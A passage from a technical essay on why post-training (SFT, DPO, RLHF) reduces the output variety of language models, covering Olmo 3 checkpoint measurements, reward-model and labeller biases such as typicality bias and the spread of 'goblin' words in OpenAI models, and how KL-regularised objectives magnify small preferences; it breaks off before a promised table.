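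The figure of −38 for Instruct compares the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the base model, but that checkpoint was trained from the Think SFT model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety. Over the Instruct model's full training history, variety went from 100% of the base model's level to 38%, 62%, 39%, and then 34%. The second round of SFT therefore raised variety by 24 points, and the largest drop, 62 points, happened during Think SFT.

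Averages over 15 tasks also hide large differences. This table shows the same stage-by-stage changes for the Instruct line on six of them.

| Task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a program will output (CRUXEval) | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| Summarising news (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| Writing stories (WritingPrompts) | −49 | −9 | −4 |
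| Contested and value-laden questions (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Difficult requests from real users (WildBench) | −61 | −2 | −1 |

On school maths, DPO increased variety and reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added. The story-writing row is most directly comparable with the results of Peeperkorn and colleagues, who used the same collection of Reddit prompts and earlier models from the same developer. They found the steepest drop at DPO, but in Olmo 3 the stories lost 49 points at SFT and 9 at DPO. In the Think line, the losses were 56 and 6. Either the newer SFT data narrowed the stories more, or the difference comes from the choice of measure, since Karouzos and colleagues did not use recall or MAUVE. Running both sets of measures on both generations of models would help separate the two explanations.

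The Think stories gained most of their varied wording at SFT, where their EAD score rose from 0.23 to 0.73. They also lost most of their variety in meaning at that stage. Between the base model and the finished Think model, EAD also roughly tripled on the value-laden questions and doubled on summaries of Reddit posts. It fell on four of the six maths and code tasks, so training does not raise EAD on every task.

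RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety, but it also kept many of the base model's weaknesses. Its models solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. Reinforcement learning on checked answers therefore need not narrow a model much. But in most respects these models had changed less than the finished models, so the result doesn't show that such training could match the finished models' quality and keep the variety.

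### Two teachers or many sources

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss of variety in the Think line to its SFT answers, which two models generated. If two models write in similar ways, a model trained on their answers learns a narrow range of answers, however many prompts the dataset contains. The Instruct data came from more sources, and variety rose again when training switched to that data.

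This is plausible, but the two lines differ in more than the number of teachers. Instruct also had different teachers, examples of calling external tools, no written reasoning and a different starting checkpoint. With only one dataset on each side, any of these differences could be responsible. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the datasets without manipulating them, and they call for direct tests.

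Some of the task results also fit poorly with the two-teacher explanation. Karouzos and colleagues describe the greater loss in the Think line at SFT as uniform across tasks, but by their own scores the Instruct line lost more on WildBench and on IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the two lines lost about the same amount. They attribute the Think model's 78% loss on PRISM to its narrow teaching data, but the finished Instruct model, which had broader data, also lost 78%.

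They also suggest that data determine when a model loses variety but not how much it has left at the end, since both lines finished at a similar level. But the two lines are not independent, because every Instruct checkpoint descends from the Think SFT model and may never have fully recovered the variety lost at that stage. A model trained from the base on varied data alone might have kept more variety.

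Experiments that did change the data provide more direct evidence. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) studied how fine-tuning on model-written data from more diverse sources affects models. They report that diverse sources can preserve the breadth of a model's output distribution and the variety of its text. This supports the general mechanism, but it can't show how much of the loss in Olmo 3 came from having two teachers.

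Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, held the training method fixed and changed the data to help models perform well in a domain for which they had no human preferences, such as news summaries when the only comparisons concerned Reddit posts. One strategy, pseudo-labelling, creates preference pairs for the target domain. A larger model writes the chosen answer, and the answer already in the dataset becomes the rejected one.

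When Llama-3.1-8B was trained only on Reddit data, using SFT alone or one of four preference methods, an automated judge preferred its news summaries to the human reference between 35% and 59% of the time. After training on the new data in both stages (or the single stage, for SFT alone), the same five methods scored between 78% and 84%. Changing the training data affected the scores more than changing the method did, but it also caused mode collapse. Data from a single strong teacher can therefore improve quality and reduce variety together, whichever preference method is used. Because the new data replaced the old in both SFT and preference training, these results still don't show which stage reduced variety.

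### The effect of written reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might itself make their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think checkpoints an empty reasoning section, so the models had to answer at once. They report that this recovered no variety on any task, and conclude that the loss of variety comes from the model's weights and not from the format.

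Their scores support the conclusion for maths and code, but not for summaries. For Reddit posts, the finished Think model's mean pairwise distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when it answered without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. For news articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22. But quality fell sharply. On one set of news articles, the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the human reference dropped from 98% to 50%, so much of the added variety may consist of worse summaries. Testing this would require comparing only summaries of similar quality.

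Karouzos and colleagues also argue that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem on their own, though Peeperkorn and colleagues recovered some variety with such a change. At each step, their method reweights the tokens that are likely under the finished model, using an equal mix of the finished model's and the base model's log-probabilities. Per-prompt diversity rose in four of the five model families, with no loss of precision. The gains were modest and the method requires running two models at once, but it can sometimes recover some variety without retraining.

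### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the variety lost in training consists of wrong answers. Suppose a base model variously answers a sum with 40, 42 and 57, and the right answer is 42. Training that removes the two wrong answers reduces variety by making the model more accurate. But if training reduces five valid ways of reaching 42 to one, the model loses variety without becoming more accurate.

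Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects on tasks with checkable answers. They computed the mean pairwise distance over all 16 answers (Dₐ), then again over the correct ones alone (D_c), for prompts with at least two correct answers. The share of the loss that persists among correct answers is

(D_c before training − D_c after) / (Dₐ before training − Dₐ after)

For the finished Think model on GSM8K, Dₐ fell from 0.172 to 0.051 and D_c fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The drop in D_c was therefore about 70% of the drop in Dₐ (0.085/0.121). The remaining 30% or so came from removing errors.

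The table compares the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report with those that follow from their published scores for the two finished models.

| Task | Reported share | Finished Think model | Finished Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 65% | 62% |

The reported shares may average over earlier checkpoints as well as the final ones, which could explain the small differences. For MBPP, the difference is large enough to change the interpretation. By the reported figure, most of the loss came from removing faulty programs, but the scores for the final checkpoints suggest that most of it was real narrowing.

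On HumanEval, Karouzos and colleagues put the share below 10%, so nearly all the lost variety would have consisted of errors. This is their least secure result, because they give the base model's accuracy on these problems as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another, and at either accuracy there are few correct programs to compare.

On all the tasks, the base model gets at least two correct answers mainly on the easier prompts, while a finished model also does so on harder ones, so the "before" and "after" values of D_c cover different sets of prompts. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, this mismatch would hide some of the narrowing. Computing both values only on prompts where both models have at least two correct answers would remove the problem.

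When a model's correct answers become less varied, users gain less from repeated sampling. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the finished Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Most of that difference arose because the Think model had little room to improve, so two models with the same starting accuracy make a fairer comparison. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on maths both scored about 49% at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

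Differences in variety can also reverse the ranking of two models. On HumanEval, the finished Think model solved 88% of problems on the first attempt and the Instruct model solved 81%. With 16 attempts, Think solved 96% and Instruct solved 98%.

### Attributing a loss in one's own pipeline

The simplest precaution is to compare each checkpoint with the one it was trained from, as well as with the base model. The Instruct SFT checkpoint has 38 points less variety than the base model but 24 points more than the checkpoint it was trained from, and only the second difference measures the effect of that round of training. It also helps to report each change as a share of the variety that remained before that stage, since a stage that follows a severe loss has few points left to remove.

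Running every post-trained checkpoint twice, once in the chat format and once with plain text to continue, controls for the effect of the chat format. Comparing the two runs shows how much of an apparent loss of variety at SFT comes from the change of prompt.

Even with these controls, a series of checkpoints shows only when variety fell. Because each stage acts on what the previous one left, a developer has to train alternative models to learn what would have happened with different data or without a given stage. A small experiment needs two SFT models trained from the same base on the same prompts, one with answers from a single teacher and the other with answers from many. The developer then runs identical DPO training on each and measures variety before and after.

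Suppose the results, as percentages of the base model's variety, look like one of these two hypothetical cases.

| | Before DPO | After DPO, case A | After DPO, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Many teachers | 75 | 70 | 40 |

In case A, the SFT data cause most of the loss of variety, and broader data would fix much of it. In case B, either stage is enough to narrow the model by itself, so broadening the SFT data or changing DPO would achieve almost nothing unless both were done. In both cases, checkpoints from the single-teacher pipeline would show the same large drop in variety at SFT and the same small drop at DPO, so the small drop is not evidence that DPO is harmless.

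Ideally, each model in the experiment should be trained more than once with different random seeds, to check that the differences between models are larger than chance variation. The Olmo 3 results can't be used to estimate that variation, because they cover one model family with a single released checkpoint for each stage. Where a full repeat costs too much, repeating the training with a smaller model or a sample of the data can at least show whether the ranking is stable.

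Without an experiment of this kind, blaming DPO by default can lead developers to change the wrong training stage. If the developers of the Think model had dropped DPO because of the story-writing results for the earlier OLMo models, they would have kept about 4 more points of the base model's variety going into the last stage, but they would still have lost 62 points at SFT.

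## Checking what the preference data and the reward model favour

If the checkpoints show that variety fell during preference training, the cause may be the preference data or the reward model. Labellers may choose answers with a certain layout or phrase more often than not, or the reward model may score such answers higher than people would. A developer can check for both before training, using much less compute than another training run.

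### Comparing chosen with rejected answers

The easiest features to check are those a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers. Phrases and part-of-speech patterns with high over-representation ratios belong on the list too. Pairs in which both answers have the feature, or neither does, say nothing about preference. For the rest, compute

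selection rate = pairs where only the chosen answer has the feature / pairs where exactly one answer has it

A selection rate of 50% means labellers showed no preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a selection rate s corresponds to a reward gap of log(s / (1 − s)).

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a public collection that many developers use to train reward models. When only one answer contained a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.64. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, a gap of about 0.18.

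With 400 usable pairs, the margin of error on a selection rate is about 5 percentage points, so testing a rare phrase requires a very large dataset. The rate also doesn't show why labellers preferred an answer. Answers with lists may be longer or more complete, and labellers may have cared only about that. A regression on several features can separate their effects from one another, but not from the effects of features it leaves out.

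### Scoring the same answer with and without a feature

A reward model will score any text, so a developer can take an answer, add a feature and see how the score changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that both texts carried traces of machine rewriting.

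The study used 100 questions per feature to test four reward models trained on Skywork and three commercial models acting as judges. Three people also judged each pair. The skew is how often a model preferred the version with the feature, and the miscalibration rate is how often it disagreed with the human majority.

Vagueness is the feature closest to what makes an answer generic. For example, a specific answer about exercise explains that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one says that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. On both vagueness and jargon, the reward models' preferences differed from those of the human majority more than half the time.

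Lists gave a different result. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the reward models' miscalibration was only about 15%. By this test, the preference for lists is not a reward-model error. It can still produce a template, because a layout that people prefer in single comparisons becomes monotonous when every answer uses it.

Across the five features, people on average slightly preferred less of a feature (mean correlation −0.12), while the reward models preferred more (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but the two correlations have opposite signs. The commercial judges made their largest errors on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

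The miscalibration formula behind these figures counts a human tie as a vote against the altered version, which overstates disagreement wherever people saw no difference. Rewriting may also change more than the intended feature. *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark of 1,000 unrewritten pairs from real conversations in which style conflicts with users' votes. Natural pairs differ in many ways at once, however, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

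Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models with new training pairs, in which a model had deliberately made the rejected answer vaguer, longer or more jargon-heavy. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, where the correction went too far. The models' average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. A developer who looked only at that score would have missed both the improvement and the overcorrection, so the feature tests are worth repeating after any repair.

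### A preference for familiar text

A developer can only count features that someone has thought of. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a more general bias that would favour many different familiar phrasings. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements to be more truthful when they are easy to process. From this they predict that labellers will prefer conventional text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. The version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps the claim that this bias plays a central role in mode collapse.

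They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. The middle term measures how familiar the answer is by its probability under a base model, which reflects ordinary text. The number α is the strength of the bias. If α is positive, the more familiar of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

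To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating. For each pair, they computed the difference in average log-probability per token under a base model, then fitted a Bradley-Terry regression to predict which answer people had rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer with a typicality advantage of one standard deviation would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness in the regression, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

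The relationship is clear, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. If clearer writing is also easier for a base model to predict, some of the measured bias is a legitimate preference for clarity.

A further test on four other datasets and five base models measured how often the preferred answer had the higher likelihood under the base model. The rates ran from 51.6% to 61.7%. Zhang and colleagues summarise them as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest is only 1.6 points above, which is within the margin of error for 2,500 pairs. Human comparisons of Reddit summaries gave the lowest rates (51.6% to 56.4%), and a second human-labelled dataset gave 56.2% to 60.8%. The other two datasets are not good evidence about human psychology, because GPT-4 labelled one and the other has a mixture of sources. The test did not control for answer quality.

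### What the bias would do to three equally good answers

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum adds a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains π_ref once, so the two combine:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the noise term cancels because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The relative probabilities of equally useful answers depend only on π_ref raised to its exponent. An exponent above 1 widens the gaps between probabilities, much as a lower sampling temperature does.

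Suppose three equally good answers, A, B and C, have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring gives 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum, 0.34, gives A 47% and the others 26% each. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and A's share rises to 77%. Lowering β to 0.05 raises it to 95%. Without the bias, the shares would stay at 40%, 30% and 30%.

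The last two results overstate what the HelpSteer estimate implies. The value of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If every answer is T tokens long, the exponent should be 1 + α/(βT). For three jokes of 20 tokens each and β = 0.1, the exponent is about 1.29, and A's share rises only from 40% to 42%.

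The bias can still matter when one answer is more familiar than another throughout. If one of two equally good answers has an average log-probability per token 0.4 higher than the other's, the estimated reward gap is 0.57 × 0.4, or about 0.23. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds in favour of the more familiar answer by about 10. The measured bias is therefore better evidence for a drift toward conventional wording than for a collapse onto the single most likely answer.

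The derivation also assumes that the reference model is the same model used to measure familiarity. Developers usually use the SFT model as the reference, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α with base models. In that case the two factors don't combine into one exponent, although the reward would still favour text to which the base model assigns high probability.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues used their explanation to design a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. If training has concentrated the model's probability on the most typical joke, asking for one joke will keep producing it. But when the prompt asks for five jokes "with their corresponding probabilities", the most typical answer is a varied list with plausible numbers attached. They argue that the list and its probabilities can approximate the variety of the base model.

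They tested it on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 samples per prompt and five per request. Except for the human ratings, the figures in the next table are averages over commercial and open models. Embedding scores are mean pairwise distances times 100. The human ratings come from a separate study in which people rated the variety of output pairs from 1 to 4, on ten topics per task.

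| | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Variety rose on every task. By the embedding scores, a plain list provided 66% of the gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. One reason may be that a model writing the third joke in a list has the first two in its context and can avoid repeating them. For stories, however, human raters saw almost no benefit from a plain list. On questions with at least 20 valid answers, such as naming a US state, 100 samples covered 10% of the valid answers with single requests, 64% with lists of 20 and 67% with Verbalized Sampling. Precision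 fell from 100% to 96% with both list methods.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, found little or no advantage in asking for probabilities. Verbalized Sampling performed about the same as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with a plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. Much of the GPT-4o gap came from the prompt format. When the format stayed the same, adding probabilities changed coverage at 100 answers by −6 to +6 points.

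The success of Verbalized Sampling is only indirect evidence for typicality bias. It shows that a model can still produce varied answers after training, which would also be true if SFT or the training objective had caused the collapse. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from each checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. With single requests, variety fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, whereas Verbalized Sampling still reached about 30 after DPO. So 71% of the loss with single requests came before the model had trained on any preference pairs, and a bias in those pairs can't explain that share.

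*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines the same contrast between single draws and descriptions, and links it to post-training for instruction following. When several options should have been equally likely, the models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the leading option had odds of more than a million to one, which no available temperature setting could overcome.

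A developer could test typicality bias directly by training one model on preference pairs selected so that the chosen answer is the more typical one exactly half the time, and another on an ordinary selection of the same size and quality. If typicality bias is a major cause of lost variety, the outputs of the model trained on the balanced pairs should be noticeably more varied.

### When a model supplies the labels

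Models now label many preference datasets, and the text a model finds familiar depends partly on its training. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), model judges gave each token of an answer from their own model family about twice the probability, on average, of a token from another family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the judges' estimated preference for their own family by 61%. The analysis does not establish whether familiarity caused the preference, but the paper recommends using the judge's log-probability for each answer as an audit signal. Developers can record it and check whether it predicts the labels.

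Switching to a labeller from another company may not help much. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that judges shared a large preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own writing. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), however, reward models ranked text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models did.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) gives a way to distinguish a preference for one model's style from a general preference for predictable text. The method takes each answer's log-likelihood per byte under one model and subtracts the average for a panel of other models. The difference is high when the answer is especially typical of that model. If the difference correlates with the reward, the reward model is favouring or penalising that model's style. Correlating the reward with the panel average would test for a general preference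 for predictable text.

Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, so it might also make the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a labeller. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. Each family's checkpoints judged pairs of stories written by the other family. They measured how far a judge's choice moved toward the more predictable story, holding length fixed.

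When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for predictability grew by as much as one percentage point in the central estimates, though growth of up to about 5 points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. The OLMo 2 judges slightly preferred predictable stories at every stage, including the base model, while the Zephyr judges slightly preferred less predictable ones. Typicality bias in small model judges therefore seems weak for fiction, and it doesn't always favour the predictable story.

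The wording of the question put to the judges was a larger problem. Before measuring preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. All the judges passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, both base models passed and every trained judge failed. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint chose the scrambled version as more creative 87% of the time. Developers who want a model to label answers for creativity should run this check first, because training on such labels could reward nonsense.

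### Words that raters may slightly prefer

Overused words such as "delve" and "intricate" are among the best-known marks of model writing. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chat models were common. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the Instruct model's. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, at more than 8,000%, but that percentage is unreliable because the base model used the word only 0.6 times per million, or once or twice in the whole collection. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

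Llama's Instruct version has gone through SFT as well as preference training, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether raters prefer the overused words. They generated thousands of versions of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of nearly equal length, in which one version used many of these words and the other few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded inattentive participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the words.

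The evidence for this is weaker than the high significance Juzek and Ward report. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a regression that allows for repeated participants and items, but its reported significance is for a difference from zero, and no preference would be 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50% and could easily be chance.

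The average may also hide opposite reactions. Participants favoured the version with more of the words 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, though they had not planned this comparison. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), also found signs that people treat "delve" differently from other overused words. Raters may favour a word until they come to associate it with AI, so old preference data may favour words that current readers dislike.

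If the 52.4% figure is right, the reward gap between whole abstracts full of such words and abstracts with few is only about 0.1. No reader would notice so small a preference, and an audit would need thousands of comparisons to detect it.

### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also spread atypical words. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model was too familiar in conversation and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the cause.

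By GPT-5.4, the words had become even more common, especially among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality for the model. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they were nearly 80 times as frequent per response with the setting as without it.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare samples from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with samples for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the samples with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by the words would do so in roughly half. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it audited or how much the scores differed.

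The samples in this comparison also differed by more than one word. An answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and rescoring the answer would show how much of the higher score came from the word itself.

The reward applied only to samples generated with the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common in those samples during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. OpenAI concludes that the habit of using creature words spread in this way.

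Reusing model outputs could then reinforce the habit. If developers include samples containing the words in a later model's SFT data, that model starts preference training with the habit already established. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and identified related habits of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, but it used goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the reuse explanation, but confirming it would require a training run without the reused samples, and OpenAI doesn't describe one.

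OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company instructed the model in Codex to avoid them. Filtering by word alone can remove good examples, since most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Typicality bias would have worked against this habit, because a base model assigns low probability to a goblin in an explanation of code. A reward can spread an odd phrase as readily as a bland one, provided the model sometimes produces the phrase during training. An audit should therefore include every word whose frequency has risen sharply between checkpoints, however unusual the word is. OpenAI's first check covered goblins only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked to include the word.

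## How strongly the objective magnifies a preference

Suppose the audit finds nothing wrong. Labellers choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time because 60% of people like it better, and the reward model has learned that preference accurately. Preference training can still produce a model that gives answer A almost every time, because the training objective magnifies fair preferences as well as those distorted by typicality bias or other labelling errors.

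### Two answers and a 60% majority

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work through a prompt with only two possible answers. Let p be the share of labellers who prefer A. Putting the Bradley-Terry reward gap, log(p / (1 − p)), into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives the odds of A against B:

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

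DPO has the same optimum. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, only the second factor matters, and for p = 0.6 it is 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1 and A gets 60%, the same as its share of the votes. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and A gets 98.3%. At β = 0.05 they are about 3,325 to 1, and A gets 99.97%. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent 1/β is usually between 10 and 100.

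| Labellers who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98.2% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Small preferences in an audit therefore deserve attention. Labellers in the Skywork data chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time. If lists were the only difference between answers, a model that used them half the time before preference training would use them 99.8% of the time at the optimum for β = 0.1. Real answers differ in many other ways, so this figure shows how strong the pressure is but doesn't predict how often a trained model will use lists.

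Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to synonyms, and expect the optimum to pick one of two nearly equal words almost every time. They are right at β = 0.01, but the claim is too strong at β = 0.1, where a 52% preference moves an even split only to 69–31. An exact tie leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged.

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Rescaling the rewards before training therefore changes the exponent even if β stays the same.

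*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where minority preferences have almost no influence on the model's output. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about reducing income inequality, on which survey respondents split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% among four policies. If the rewards were the logarithms of those shares and the reference model gave the four policies equal probability, the trained model would choose the leading policy more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

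Whether this is a fault depends on why the labellers disagree. If 40% of people simply prefer B, a model that gives A 98% of the time misrepresents them. If B is worse and the 40% chose it by mistake, the exponent works like a majority vote and removes the errors. The fitted reward gap is the same in both cases. Labellers disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that Slocum and colleagues used, and they cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to random noise.

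### What the KL penalty protects

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the lost variety. This sounds odd, because without the penalty the best possible model would put everything on the top-scoring answer. Their point is that the penalty combines two terms:

β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · H(π, π₀) − β · H(π)

H(π) is the model's entropy, which is high when its probability is spread over many answers. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β scales both the entropy bonus and the cross-entropy penalty. At β = 0.1 or 0.01, the entropy bonus is small compared with ordinary differences in reward.

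The penalty also discourages verbatim repetition much more than templates. If a model keeps only a subset of the reference model's answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged, the divergence is −log q, where q is the subset's total probability under the reference. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers open with "Great question". A model that always opens that way, and is otherwise the same, has a divergence of 4.6, so the penalty is 0.46 reward points at β = 0.1. If the opening raises the reward by one point, the optimum uses it in 99.6% of answers. A model that always gives the same 200-token answer, with an average log-probability of −1 per token under the reference, has a divergence of 200, so the penalty is 20 reward points.

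*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a formal argument that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse, because the optimum gives every answer some probability. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero is a very weak guarantee. With β = 0.001 and two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so no user will ever see the lower-reward answer.

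### One peak or several

An older explanation attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF uses KL(π ‖ π₀), known as reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL, or KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers. Textbooks illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. Reverse KL is therefore called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

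Some recent work still relies on this explanation. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) link mode-seeking reverse KL to the fall in pass@k after reinforcement learning on checked answers, and argue for using other divergences. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, call reverse KL the root cause.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute it. The bell-curve picture applies when the model is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match a target with many peaks by minimising either divergence, so they ask whether the target has many peaks in the first place. They count it as multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Taking logarithms of the RLHF optimum gives the comparison between any two answers:

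log(π(y₁) / π(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

When rewards differ and β is small, the last term dominates and the target has one peak. When rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers to a maths problem, the last term is zero and the target keeps the reference model's ratio for any β. If the reference model solves a problem by algebra 99 times for every time it uses geometry, the target does too.

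Between these cases, β determines which answer is more probable at the optimum. In one of the paper's simulations, two good answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the lower-scoring one is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The optimum makes them equally probable only at β ≈ 0.132. With a larger β it favours the lower-scoring answer, and with a smaller β it favours the higher-scoring one.

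Penalising with forward KL gives a different optimum:

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The table shows the results of both formulas for the 60% preference with an even reference model.

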